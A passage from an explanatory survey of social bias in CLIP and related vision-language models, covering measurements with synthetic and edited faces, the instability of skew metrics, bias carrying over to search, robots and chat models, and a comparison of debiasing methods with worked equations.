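A broader smile generally moved a face towards positive words and away from negative ones. Changes in lighting or pose moved a face towards or away from both kinds of words together, so they seem to affect how well any description of character fits. In forced choice, flat lighting could produce more insulting labels if it brings a face closer to every trait word than to "person". A group whose photographs had flatter lighting would then get more of these labels for reasons unrelated to race.

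The distinctive patterns for Black women were much weaker or absent in the real photographs of FairFace and UTKFace. Hausladen and colleagues think uncontrolled differences between real photographs hide the patterns. They may be right, but all the artificial faces came from one image-generation method and they tested only one version of CLIP, so some of the patterns could be specific to that combination. On six common bias measures, though, the artificial faces gave results similar to those for real ones.

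### Editing faces in real photographs

In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a Google image model to change the faces in real photographs while leaving the clothes, pose and background nearly untouched. They took eight photographs for each of six occupations and made ten versions of each photograph, one for each combination of five races and two genders, for a total of 480 images.

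The study, from January 2026, tests chat models, not CLIP. The five models are GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus, DeepSeek-VL2 and Llama 3.2 90B. They had to choose between two versions of a photograph, pick a salary bracket or education level for a single person, or recommend a salary in dollars from a portrait and a short biography.

Differences between groups remained when only the face changed, but their size and direction depended on the task. When the models compared two pictures, they tended to choose the man as the higher earner and the woman as the safer person to approach. GPT-5 also tended to choose the man as better educated in these comparisons, but it rated women as more educated when it judged one picture at a time. Racial gaps in recommended salaries varied by occupation and were largest for chief executives.

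When a model must choose between two pictures, a slight but steady preference can make the result nearly certain, much as a small gap in similarity can decide CLIP's label. For income, Gemini almost always favoured the same group in 79% of the possible pairings of groups. DeepSeek had the opposite problem. It often gave the same multiple-choice answer whatever the picture, so its answers barely differed between groups and it would look fair on a measure of disparity.

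Chen and colleagues also compared Gemini's answers for controlled images with its answers for ordinary photographs, whose contexts differ. Gender differences were larger with the ordinary photographs. Racial differences in salary were also larger, but the effects on education were mixed. Uncontrolled photographs can therefore hide or exaggerate a disparity.

### Objects and backgrounds

In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) studied how much the contents of a picture other than the person affect the measured bias of CLIP, using four photograph collections used to test for gender bias. They first trained classifiers to predict a person's gender from either a list of the objects in the picture or the background with the person blacked out. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

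They then hid 10% of the objects or slightly blurred the background, repeated a retrieval test with queries such as "a photo of an unkind person", and calculated the percentage change in MaxSkew. The table gives the results for CLIP B/32 in per cent.

| Collection | Gender guessed from objects | Gender guessed from background | Change after hiding objects | Change after blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
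| COCO-gender | 76.3 | 60.9 | 11.6 | 14.3 |
| FACET | 70.6 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 9.9 |
| MIAP | 73.3 | 58.3 | 18.2 | 4.7 |
| PHASE | 81.3 | 66.3 | 14.7 | 43.1 |

Blurring the images slightly changed nine of the first ten results that one SigLIP model returned for "unkind person". Image edits also changed how models ranked by bias. The chat model Qwen2-VL was the least biased of its group on the original FACET pictures, but the second most biased after the researchers hid some objects in them.

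Hirota and colleagues conclude that such tests reflect these other features rather than actual gender bias. That seems too strong for CLIP, because a change of 10% or 20% leaves most of the score in place. But the edits were mild and left most of the objects and background visible, so the results don't show how much bias would remain with the face alone. The percentages also omit the direction of the change, and they become large when the original score is small. Hirota and colleagues recommend reporting each bias score with its sensitivity to such edits, which would at least warn readers about unstable results.

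Changing brightness had little effect in most of these tests, although lighting mattered as much as age in the experiment with artificial faces. The two results are compatible because Hausladen and colleagues measured changes in the similarity of individual faces, while Hirota and colleagues measured the balance of men and women in search results. If a change in brightness affects both genders alike, it shifts many similarities without altering that balance.

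Another question is what should count as bias. Someone who searches for "doctor" and sees mostly men gets the same result whether CLIP responded to the men's faces or their neckties. Controlled pictures are the right choice for finding out what a face contributes, and ordinary pictures for finding out what users will see.

### Rare labels and equal rates

Some disagreements come from arithmetic, because Max Skew for labels is unstable when a label is rare. If a model calls 0.1% of one group and 0.6% of another "criminal", the skew is

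$$\frac{0.6-0.1}{0.1}=5.0$$

In groups of 1,000 people, this means one person labelled in one group and six in the other. Even if there were no real difference between the groups, seven labels would split six to one or more unevenly about one time in eight.

If the model labels 30% of both groups "criminal", the skew is zero, although 600 of the 2,000 people got the label. Likewise, a search for "criminal" that returns equal numbers of every group has a MaxSkew of zero, even though nobody in the pictures has committed a crime. A reader also needs the harm rate and an estimate of how much the ratio could vary by chance.

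### Different pictures, different rankings

A single score for a collection can also hide differences within it. Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, compared 29 OpenCLIP models on PHASE, a collection of web photographs labelled with the gender, skin tone and other attributes of the people in them. They measured how evenly the models find the right captions for pictures of different groups. They then clustered the pictures by their embeddings into sets with recognisable themes, such as sports or guitars, and ranked the models again within each set.

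The table gives the correlation between the ranking on all the pictures and the ranking within each set, for gender bias.

| Set of pictures | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Watermarked photographs | 0.59 |
| Music | 0.29 |
| Walking | 0.16 |
| Sports | −0.01 |
| Guitars | −0.12 |

Only the correlation for watermarked photographs was statistically significant. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest bias on pictures with guitars. Some of this variation is probably noise, since the researchers accepted sets with as few as 100 pictures, and a handful of wrong captions could change a model's rank. Either way, a company that picks the model that was least biased on a public test cannot assume that it will also be the least biased on the company's own pictures.

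### From embeddings to search results

These scores matter more if they predict how applications behave. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do for search. Ghate was also first author of the study of 131 CLIP models. The paper covered three models (OpenAI's CLIP B/32 and L/14, and BLIP-2) and six groups formed from three races and two genders.

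In one experiment, the researchers calculated an association score for each of 1,000 pictures of Black women from the picture's similarity to 25 very positive and 25 very negative words. They then used each picture to retrieve the 500 closest sentences from about 20,000 of the form "This is the word happy", and averaged the ratings that people had given the words in those sentences for pleasantness. They calculated the rank correlation between the association scores and the average ratings. Other experiments went from text to images, or measured which groups a search returned.

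Across 114 such analyses, the correlation averaged 0.83. Forty-two of them were baselines that tested, for example, whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words, but the rest had nearly the same average. The weakest correlations included 0.51 for Asian men and 0.53 for Black men in one experiment with BLIP-2. Correlations tended to be higher in CLIP L/14 than in the smaller B/32.

High correlations are unsurprising because both numbers come from the same embeddings. A picture that lies close to 25 pleasant words will usually lie close to other pleasant words too. Ghate and colleagues reply that the relationship isn't trivial, since its strength varies between groups. Their result shows that an embedding score can stand in for a search test on the same model. But each correlation compares pictures or texts within a single model, so it doesn't show that a model with a larger gap between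 groups produces more biased searches. The correlation could be perfect across pictures of Black women even in a model that treats Black and White women the same on average.

### From the encoder to a larger system

Ramos and colleagues compared ten OpenCLIP models with similar accuracy (60% to 65%) but different amounts of bias. They connected each image encoder to the same small language model, Microsoft's Phi-3, and trained only the two-layer network between them, which converts image embeddings into a form the language model can use. The resulting systems could answer questions about pictures and write captions.

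The researchers then calculated 28 rank correlations between the bias of the original CLIP models and that of the finished systems, using several measures of bias by gender, skin tone and ethnicity. The strongest correlation was 0.61, with a p-value of 0.06, so none was statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. A CLIP model that worked better for lighter-skinned people did not necessarily lead to a system with the same bias.

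| | Ghate and colleagues | Ramos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Searching for texts or images | Answering questions and writing captions |
| Training after CLIP | None | A network connecting CLIP to a language model |
| What each correlation compares | Pictures or texts within one model | Ten models |
| Result | 0.83 on average | 0.61 at most, none significant |

Both conclusions can be true because they concern different embeddings. The first result applies to embeddings used exactly as CLIP produces them. In the second experiment, training changed the embeddings before they reached the language model.

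Ramos and colleagues think this training erased the differences between encoders, because all ten had to fit the same fixed language model and so ended up with similar representations. To check, they compared how each system arranges the pictures in PHASE relative to one another. The average similarity between models rose from 0.940 before training to 0.994 afterwards, and the variation shrank to less than a fifth of what it had been. They conclude that the encoder's original bias is largely irrelevant to the finished system.

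The experiment is too small for so firm a conclusion. With ten models, a rank correlation has to be about 0.65 to be statistically significant, and a study of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.5 about 70% of the time. The chosen encoders also came from one family and were very similar. More importantly, if all ten systems were equally biased because of associations their encoders share, the correlation would still be zero. A stronger test would use less similar encoders, such as the original SigLIP and SigLIP 2, which differ greatly in their preference for matching objects with "men", even at the same model size.

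### Object detectors and a robot

Earlier studies examined systems that use CLIP more directly. In *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Disparities Between Gender Groups*, Hall, Gustafson and colleagues (2023) tested CLIP alongside Detic, which draws boxes around objects, and LSeg, which assigns a class to each pixel. Detic and LSeg both rely on CLIP to recognise classes that users type. The test covered 408 kinds of objects and other concepts in 25,215 photographs that show either women or men.

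All three models recognised many concepts better in pictures of one gender. They found neckties more reliably in pictures of men, for example. For many concepts, all three did better with the same gender. Averaged over all concepts, the differences largely cancelled out, so the models would appear to treat the genders equally on a summary score. Detic and LSeg also differed by gender in calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. An application that accepts only confident answers could therefore miss the same object more often in pictures of one gender.

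The agreement between the models suggests that CLIP's biases carry over, but it could also come from the shared test pictures. Hall and colleagues found that the dataset labels the tie of a halter swimsuit as "necktie", so any model that has learned only the usual meaning would do worse on pictures of women. They repeated the test on a second dataset and found 20 objects for CLIP and 15 for Detic with a sizeable gap in the same direction in both datasets, so mistakes in one dataset cannot explain all the gaps. The gaps also tended to match gender associations in word2vec, an older language model trained only on news articles. They take this as a sign that language contributes to the bias.

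A robot can act on such a match. In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022) audited a published method that uses CLIP to control a simulated robot arm. They gave it blocks with portraits of people on them and commands such as "pack the criminal block in the brown box". In one trial, the robot put the block with a Black man's portrait in the box, then the block with a White man's. Over many trials, its choices followed racial and gender stereotypes, and it was less likely to recognise women and people of colour.

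No portrait can show that someone is a criminal, so the robot should have left both blocks alone. Hundt and colleagues point out that a robot with its emergency stop pressed would do better on such commands than the one they tested. The command works like a class set without a harmless option, so a system that always acts on the best match will pick one of the blocks. The experiment shows that a control system can turn a demeaning match into action, but because it was a simulation, it does not show how often people give robots such commands.

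### Chat models with images

Girrbach and colleagues found that gender biases in the image generator Stable Diffusion follow the captions in LAION-400M, but the generator was trained on similar captions, so CLIP's contribution is unclear. Its contribution is also unclear in chat models that accept images. Some, such as LLaVA, contain CLIP's image encoder, but also a language model with its own stereotypes.

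Recent tests find more bias when these models are given an image of a person than when they are given a text description. *Edu-MMBias* (2026), a benchmark for educational settings, reports negligible bias when GPT-4o is given a text description of a person. Bias rises sharply with images, particularly for race, social class and health. The study suggests that images bypass safeguards that developers built for text.

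*Melange* (2026) turns an established set of text questions about stereotypes into pictures. Moving from text to images lowered the models' fairness scores by 0.291 on average, and the drop depended on model family as well as size. About three-quarters of the models' biased answers matched the common stereotype.

The models in *Melange* identified the relevant attributes in the pictures with 90–95% accuracy, so poor recognition does not explain the drop. They still answered questions that they should have declined. This suggests that the problem arises in the later stages of the system, where the language model generates the answer, though an encoder can recognise a group correctly and still pass on stereotyped associations with it.

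## Can bias be removed when the classes are not known in advance?

Bias can be only partly removed when the classes are not known in advance. Several methods weaken the associations between gender and the classes a user types, even classes their developers never tried, but how well they work depends on the words and pictures in the test. One of the simplest methods almost closed the gap between how often CLIP gave crime labels to women and to men, but it also more than tripled the share of people who received one.

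### What a repair has to do

A developer who corrects bias in CLIP can check a few hundred words, but CLIP has no fixed list of labels, so a user may type a word that the developer did not check. Software can still compute a correction for that word when the user types it, but nobody will have tested the result.

The repair must also keep social information that the user wants. Someone who searches for "a female doctor" or "an elderly man" should get those pictures, whereas a search for "a doctor" should not favour men. Some words imply a gender without stating it. A search for "nun", for example, should not return as many men as women.

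### Removing a direction from the text embeddings

The simplest method, which Chuang and colleagues proposed in 2023, changes only the text embeddings and needs no training. It treats the difference between "man" and "woman" as a direction in the embedding space and removes that direction from every text embedding.

Write the directions to remove as the columns of a matrix A. For a text embedding y, the goal is the closest vector u that is at right angles to every column, so that $A^\top u=0$. The part to subtract must be a combination of the columns, $Ac$, which gives $y=Ac+u$. Multiplying both sides by $A^\top$ eliminates u and leaves $A^\top y=A^\top A\,c$. Solving for c and subtracting $Ac$ from y gives

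$$u=Py,\qquad P=I-A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$$

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged.

Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers, the first for gender and the second for everything else. Let "woman" be (0.8, 0.6) and "man" (−0.8, 0.6). The difference between them is (1.6, 0), so $A^\top A=2.56$ and

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}-\frac{1}{2.56}\begin{pmatrix}2.56&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

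Suppose the embedding of "nurse" is (0.28, 0.96). Its cosine similarity is 0.94 to a woman's picture at (0.6, 0.8) and 0.60 to a man's picture at (−0.6, 0.8). Projection sets the first coordinate to zero, which turns "nurse" into (0, 0.96) and makes its similarity to both pictures 0.80. But the same projection turns both "woman" and "man" into (0, 0.6), so a search for women would no longer favour pictures of women.

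The choice of columns in A also matters. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the usual version for filling A with the embeddings of the group texts themselves, such as "a photo of a female doctor", instead of the differences between them. This also removes what those texts have in common, including "doctor". In the two-dimensional example, using "woman" and "man" as two columns would make P zero and erase every text. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so most of the content remains, but the projection may still remove much of what makes a text describe a person.

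Chuang and colleagues also proposed a calibrated version, which adjusts P so that pairs such as "male doctor" and "female doctor" end up close together. Somebody has to write such pairs for each new class. *Target Bias Is All You Need* avoids this by training small networks using only words for the bias, such as 72 gendered nouns generated by GPT-3.5. Its supplement reports a test on birds, in which a misleading background can make a land bird look like a water bird. With one CLIP model, the networks raised accuracy for the worst group from 45% to 67%, while the calibrated projection reached 64%. With another model, the projection did better, reaching 70% while the networks reached 50%.

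### Learned tokens and neutral text

Berg and colleagues (2022) put a few learned tokens, which are vectors that take the place of words, in front of the user's text. They trained the tokens to make a second network fail at predicting a person's gender or race from the similarities between images and texts. Another term in the loss keeps captions close to their own pictures. Training requires portraits with group labels and a set of texts.

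SANER, a method from 2025, adds a small layer on top of the text encoder. The layer is trained on captions in which words such as "woman" have been replaced with "person", so that each neutral caption becomes equally similar to its "female" and "male" versions. After training, the layer changes only texts that name no group, so "a female doctor" keeps its original embedding.

*Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on image search, using FairFace portraits, the CLIP B/16 model and four lists of queries. The table gives MaxSkew for gender among the first 1,000 results. Some rows come from earlier papers.

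| Method | 29 adjectives | 41 occupations | 33 activities | 25 stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.229 | 0.337 | 0.195 | 0.338 |
| Projection | 0.154 | 0.374 | 0.150 | 0.520 |
| Learned tokens | 0.119 | 0.298 | 0.193 | 0.287 |
| SANER | 0.089 | 0.145 | 0.077 | not reported |
| Bend-VLM | 0.108 | 0.102 | 0.098 | 0.091 |

Projection reduced the skew for adjectives and activities but increased it for occupations and stereotypes. With two groups of equal size, a rise in skew from 0.338 to 0.520 means the overrepresented group's share of the results grows from about 70% to about 84%. The learned tokens nearly halved the skew for adjectives but barely changed it for activities, as one would expect if they work best on texts like those used in training.

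Bend-VLM gave the most even results. It computes a separate correction for each query, which may be why it depends less on the type of word. In principle, per-query corrections suit user-written classes better than one that developers set in advance.

### Attention heads in the image encoder

Changing the text does not change the image encoder. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of that encoder responsible for gender and age bias. The encoder they studied, an L/14 model trained on LAION-2B, has 384 attention heads, which are small units that gather information from different parts of a picture. Its final embedding is a sum of contributions from these heads and other components.

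The researchers compared each head's contribution with text embeddings for occupations and for groups such as "woman" or "older person", and selected four heads that seemed to encode gender. They replaced each selected head's contribution with its average over all pictures, which removes the information that head adds about any particular picture. They tested this on 25,416 FACET photographs of people in 42 occupations.

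The overall association between gender and the predicted occupation fell only slightly, from 0.381 to 0.362 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect on doctors was larger. Before the change, the model correctly classified 13.4% of female doctors and labelled 78.2% of them as nurses, compared with 37.2% and 39.4% for male doctors. Afterwards, it correctly classified 29.6% of the women and labelled 55.3% as nurses, while the results for men hardly changed. A single head in the last layer accounted for most of this improvement. Accuracy for nurses fell by 5.4 percentage points because the model now labelled more of them as doctors.

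The same approach failed for age. The model recognised 89.3% of young guards and 44.8% of older ones, and switching off three suspected heads did not help the older group.

Yasser and colleagues present the method as a way to diagnose bias, not to remove it. Even for diagnosis, it needs to be tested on new pictures, because they tried 2,400 combinations of selection thresholds and kept the one that most reduced bias on these photographs without lowering accuracy. Four randomly chosen heads from the same layers had no effect on bias, but that is a weak control because the researchers did not also pick the best of many random sets.

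### Switching off interpretable features

An and colleagues' method, DebiasLens, uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the embedding from that list. The numbers, called features, are often easier to interpret than those in the original embedding. The researchers looked for features that were active for at least 90% of one group's examples but not for other groups. They set the strongest such feature for each group to zero, reconstructed the embedding, and mixed 60% of the result with 40% of the original.

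For the model in the table above, this worked best when applied to text. The skew was 0.071 for adjectives, 0.162 for occupations, 0.142 for activities and 0.081 for stereotypes. In a larger CLIP model, changing the images worked better than changing the text. The two improvements did not add together in either model when both were changed.

A control experiment casts doubt on whether switching off gender features is what reduced gender skew in the image encoder. The skew started at about 0.19. With the reconstructed embedding alone, switching off the gender features reduced it to 0.105, and switching off random features reduced it to 0.106. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the reconstruction, which loses information. The choice of features mattered more for age and race. Switching off age features reduced age skew to 0.727, compared with 0.901 for random features, and switching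 off race features reduced race skew to 0.435, compared with 0.576.

The reconstruction also reduced accuracy on ten easy ImageNet classes, from 99.5% to 97.5% with the 60% mix and to 59.1% with the reconstruction alone. The researchers trained the autoencoder without group labels but needed those labels to find the features.

### Removing part of the direction from text and images

Lian and colleagues correct both kinds of embedding without training. For each text a user types, GPT-5 writes versions that name a group, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor", with several phrasings of each. The method averages the embeddings for each group and uses the differences between the averages as the directions to reduce. Every version contains "doctor", so its effect largely cancels out in these differences.

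The method then splits the original embedding into a part along these directions, of length p, and a part at right angles to them, of length q. Plain projection reduces the first part to zero. Lian and colleagues reduce it to a smaller value α and enlarge the other part so that the whole keeps length 1. The change also makes the embedding less similar to the original, by

$$V(\alpha)=1-\alpha p-q\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}$$

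Their solution chooses the α for which the remaining bias and the loss of similarity are the same fraction of their largest possible values, $\alpha/p=V(\alpha)/(1-q)$. Solving this equation gives

$$\alpha=\frac{E-q\sqrt{E^2-p^2}}{E^2+q^2},\qquad E=p+\frac{1-q}{p}$$

For "nurse" in the earlier example, p is 0.28 and q is 0.96, so α is about 0.108. The gap in similarity to "nurse" between the woman's picture and the man's falls from 0.34 to 0.13, or to 0.05 if the method also corrects the pictures. The method leaves some bias by design. It keeps 39% of the gender component of "nurse", and this share approaches 38% for texts with a weaker link to gender. The method guarantees a limit on how far an embedding can move, but Lian and colleagues note that this does not directly guarantee accuracy on a task.

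The compromise worked well in search. On Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, MaxSkew for gender fell from 0.203 to 0.118, and the right picture was among the first five results in 90.4% of searches, compared with 91.0% before. Plain projection did worse on both measures, at 0.141 and 84.4%. The compromise helped less in classification, where the gender gap in accuracy fell from 49.8 to 47.5 percentage points for the FACET occupation with the largest gap.

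Lian and colleagues also tested whether the image generator Stable Diffusion still shows a gender the user requests after the methods are applied to its text encoder. When prompts named one of 34 occupations but no gender, plain projection and the new method both reduced the average imbalance from about 84:16 to 78:22. The researchers then named a gender in the prompts and checked the images for the five prompts with the poorest match between text and image. The requested gender appeared in 75.4% of these images with the unmodified generator, 74.6% with the new method, and only 53.4% with plain projection.

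### Correcting only some queries

*Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* found that existing debiasing methods often greatly weaken the match between images and texts. *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to limit this damage by correcting only the queries that seem to need it.

The method first finds the best match for a query, such as the picture closest to a typed text. It then compares the picture's similarity to the query with its average similarity to texts that name social groups. If the first value exceeds the second by less than 0.02, the method treats the query as sensitive to bias. For example, if "golden retriever" has a similarity of 0.28 to its best picture, and "man" and "woman" average 0.17 for that picture, the gap is 0.11 and the method makes no correction. If the values for "doctor" are 0.25 and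 0.24, the gap is only 0.01, so the method applies the correction.

The software then adjusts the encoder for that one query in several small steps. Each step rewards good matches and, for sensitive queries, an even mix of groups in the results. Afterwards, the software resets the encoder.

Using group directions learned from UTKFace reduced gender MaxSkew from 0.114 to 0.051 on UTKFace and from 0.478 to 0.053 on FACET. Age skew fell on UTKFace but stayed at 0.74 on FACET, where faces are often small or partly hidden. In an experiment on age, correcting every query reduced ImageNet accuracy from 68.3% to 54.0%, whereas correcting only the selected queries raised it to 70.4%. Most of that gain came from a larger CLIP model that guided the adjustments. In the gender test, a guide the same size as the original model gave 68.7%.

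The selection rule started the correction for 99.9% of queries on UTKFace, a portrait collection, and 0.1% of queries on ImageNet. This check covers only two extremes and does not show what happens when a query names a gender. The rule also missed some FACET queries where objects or scenery dominated the best match. Corrected queries took 467 milliseconds instead of 4.5. The experiments handled only one attribute at a time. The method is designed to give each group an equal share, which is not always what a user wants.

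### Rebalancing the training data

Changing the training data could weaken an association before the model learns it. *CLIP The Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and Steiner, 2024) presents an algorithm for this called Multi-Modal Moment Matching, which is designed to reduce imbalances in how often each group appears and in how often it appears with another attribute, such as an occupation.

Suppose 80 of 100 pictures captioned "nurse" show women and 20 show men. Keeping all 20 pictures of men and only 20 of women would remove the association between nurses and women but discard 60 pictures. Giving the pictures of men four times as much weight would keep all 100, but the model would learn what male nurses look like from only 20 examples.

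Balancing pairs of attributes can also miss combinations of three. For example, half the people in a dataset could be nurses, made up only of White women and Black men in equal numbers, while the other half are Black women and White men in equal numbers. Gender, race and occupation would then be balanced in every pair, although no nurse would be a Black woman. Developers also have to choose which attributes to balance, so a class they did not think of may still be associated with a particular group. SigLIP 2's much weaker bias toward "men" suggests that filtering can change a general default, but it does not show that bias fell for every occupation or insult.

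Even removing repeated images from the training data can change a model's bias. *FairDeDup* (Slyman, 2024) compared CLIP-style models trained on LAION-400M with and without images that are close in meaning. Ordinary removal strengthened some biases and weakened others, while a fairness-aware version gave fairer results in nearly all the cases studied.

### More equal crime labels, and more of them

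Al Sahili and colleagues tested three of the text methods on labels that can demean people. They applied the calibrated projection to CLIP and OpenCLIP, and the learned tokens and SANER only to OpenCLIP. With projection, the smaller CLIP model gave these results on FairFace:

| Measure for crime labels | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Max Skew between women and men | 1.19 | 0.11 |
| Average Max Skew between races | 1.81 | 2.95 |
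| Share of portraits with a crime label | 8% | 28% |

The crime-label results from before and after debiasing appear comparable. Both runs use the same portraits and measures. A different class set or scoring rule would probably also have shifted the results for the other two methods, but their share of crime labels stays within four percentage points of the original. The exact wording of the classes is uncertain. *Data Matters Most* lists the 21 classes from OpenAI's test, while *Size ≠ Fairness* reports the same original figures but describes captions that combine a group with a crime word.

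The figures for stereotypes are less trustworthy because some look like copying errors. For OpenCLIP on FairFace, projection supposedly raised labels for low agency to 82.76% in both encoders, from 2% in the smaller one and 35% in the larger one. Another pair of values, 12.46% and 43.19%, appears for two different models on two different sets of photographs.

The next table summarises the crime results for all the models on both FairFace and PATA. Each test is one model on one set of photographs.

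| Method | Tests | Gender skew fell | Race skew fell | Change in crime labels (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 12 | 9 | 3 | +3 to +20 |
| Learned tokens | 8 | 5 | 2 | −2 to 0 |
| SANER | 8 | 4 | 5 | −2 to +4 |

Al Sahili and colleagues conclude that these methods reduce harm without eliminating it, and that learned tokens give the largest reductions in race skew for crime. Their figures don't support either statement well. Projection increased crime labels in every test, with the smallest rise, from 5% to 8%, for the larger CLIP model on PATA. Learned tokens increased race skew in six of eight tests.

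The increase may come from the competing classes. Al Sahili and colleagues applied the projection to every caption, including ordinary ones such as "a photo of a white woman". Removing gender and race from that caption removes much of what matches it to a particular portrait, so "a photo of a thief" can outscore it more easily. SANER leaves captions that name a group unchanged, and the researchers put the learned tokens only in front of the sensitive texts. Crime labels changed much less with those two methods, which fits this explanation. A direct test would be to apply the projection only to the seven harmful classes and check whether the increase disappears.

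### Equal harm and less harm

If the skew refers to all crime labels together and the groups of women and men are equal in size, the table's skew of 1.19 and average of 8% imply that one gender received crime labels about 5% of the time and the other about 11%. After projection, the rates were about 27% and 30%, so the gap had almost closed but both groups were worse off.

Max Skew can fall in this way because it is a ratio. If a repair adds the same c percentage points to both groups' rates, the skew changes from

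$$\frac{p_A-p_B}{p_B}\quad\text{to}\quad\frac{p_A-p_B}{p_B+c}$$

where $p_A$ is the higher rate. The difference stays the same and the denominator grows. Adding 20 points to rates of 11% and 5% reduces the skew from 1.2 to 0.24. The reverse can happen too, as when adding the class "child" reduced harmful labels but raised Max Skew between age groups.

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, propose a rule against such outcomes. A repair should leave no group with worse results than it had under a well-trained ordinary model. Writing R for a group's average error or harm, the condition is

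$$R_{\text{repaired}}(g)\le R_{\text{original}}(g)\quad\text{for every group } g$$

By this rule, the projection fails for both women and men. The rule suits demeaning labels because nobody benefits when another group is insulted as often as their own.

Disparity still matters under this rule. A repair that reduced the rates from 11% and 5% to 9% and 1% would help both groups, but almost all the remaining insults would be applied to one of them. That could strengthen a stereotype even as the total falls. Image search differs because the number of top places is fixed. If more women appear among the first ten results for "doctor", fewer men can, so balance is a reasonable goal for that search, though not for a search for "criminal".

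### Comparing methods under the same conditions

In February 2026, Tan and colleagues built a benchmark of seven image collections and included two methods for reducing bias in CLIP. FairerCLIP reduces the statistical dependence between the embeddings and the social group. SFID finds the numbers in an embedding that reveal the group and replaces them with neutral values. The table gives the worse-served group's accuracy, then the gap between the two groups, both in per cent.

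| Task and groups compared | CLIP | FairerCLIP | SFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavy hair, women and men | 67.4 / 16.0 | 67.3 / 15.6 | 66.4 / 13.7 |
| Gender, White and other people | 95.9 / 1.9 | 96.1 / 1.7 | 96.0 / 1.6 |
| Race, women and men | 57.2 / 0.3 | 56.4 / 0.9 | 51.6 / 2.4 |
| Visible face, women and men | 31.4 / 7.1 | 31.7 / 6.3 | 31.5 / 7.4 |
| Type of bird, by background | 74.5 / 7.0 | 73.5 / 8.6 | 72.8 / 5.8 |

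Neither method reliably narrows the gaps, although the researchers let both use validation data for tuning. SFID's result for wavy hair is another case where the gap narrowed because performance got worse. Accuracy fell from 83.4% to 80.1% for the better-served group and from 67.4% to 66.4% for the other. The visible-face task is weak evidence about fairness, because CLIP was right only 33% of the time on a question with two possible answers.

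Tan and colleagues also tested methods for ordinary image classifiers trained on each task. Resampling, which rebalances the training examples, improved accuracy for both groups on only two of seven datasets. Randomly altering the training images, a standard technique not designed for fairness, improved accuracy for both groups on all seven. This result is useful when the task is known in advance, but it doesn't show that the technique would reduce bias in CLIP for classes a user has not yet written.

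### Which methods faced unfamiliar classes?

The benchmark used fixed tasks, so it does not test user-written classes. Other studies went further, to different degrees:

| Method | Test beyond its design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | Adjectives, occupations, activities, stereotypes, crime words | Sometimes increased skew; increased crime labels |
| Learned tokens | Occupations and activities | Little change |
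| SANER | Adjectives, occupations, activities, crime words | Less skew in search; mixed for crime labels |
| Interpretable features | The same four lists of queries | Usually less skew |
| Attention heads | None: chosen and tested on the same occupations | Not known |
| Closed-form method | Occupations and captions, without tuning | Less skew in search; small gains in classification |
| Selective correction | A new picture collection | Large gain for gender, almost none for age |

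Some studies test debiased models on unfamiliar classes only for accuracy. *IndicFairFace* (2026) reports that reducing geographical bias in a MetaCLIP model lowered its average accuracy by only 0.13% across 35 benchmarks, which include cars and aircraft. This shows that the change had little effect on accuracy in other tasks, but not whether it reduced bias in other classes.

Al Sahili and colleagues ran the only test in the table that counted how often people received demeaning labels. The others measured the balance of search results or the accuracy of harmless labels, but the projection's results show that balance can improve while demeaning labels become more common. A more demanding test would keep a list of words secret until developers had finalised their methods, then report how often each group received harmful labels, using several sets of competing classes.

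## Who decides which classes are used, and what limits apply?

The person who types a query decides which classes the model uses, and as of the end of 2026 few binding rules limit that choice. OpenAI advised against any deployed use of CLIP but released the model under a licence that permits deployment. The European Union prohibits inferring race, religion and a few other traits from people's biometric data, with an exception for law enforcement. Companies that sell free-text search of camera footage block some queries, using lists they write themselves.

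### From training a detector to typing a word

Radford and colleagues give the example of searching department-store pictures for shoplifters, which they describe as a task "for which AI may be unfit". A company once had to train a detector for this task, but with CLIP a store employee only has to type one word.

The employee makes only some of the decisions. The model's developer chose the captions from which the model learned what a "shoplifter" looks like. The company that sells the search software chooses the prompt template, the score a picture needs to appear in the results, and any words the software will refuse. A guard then decides what to do about the person in the picture. If the guard stops an honest customer, each party can blame another.

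The developer cannot state one error rate for all these uses, because the rate depends on the list of classes. In OpenAI's test on photographs of celebrities, CLIP named the right person 59.2% of the time when choosing among 100 names and 43.3% of the time among 1,000. Its accuracy on surveillance-camera images fell from 91.8% to 51.1% when the list included a nearly right caption. CLIP did little better than chance in a separate test of small details, such as whether someone was standing in the corner of the picture. A shoplifter and a customer putting a phone away can look almost the same in a still image, so the 91.8% is a poor guide to how well CLIP would find shoplifters.

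### Should the maker restrict the model's uses?

One view is that the developer should test the model and rule out the uses it is unfit for. The developer knows the training data, which outsiders often cannot see, and one good test can protect many later users. For example, a shopkeeper using the model is unlikely to discover that adding the class "child" removes most of the harmful labels on small children.

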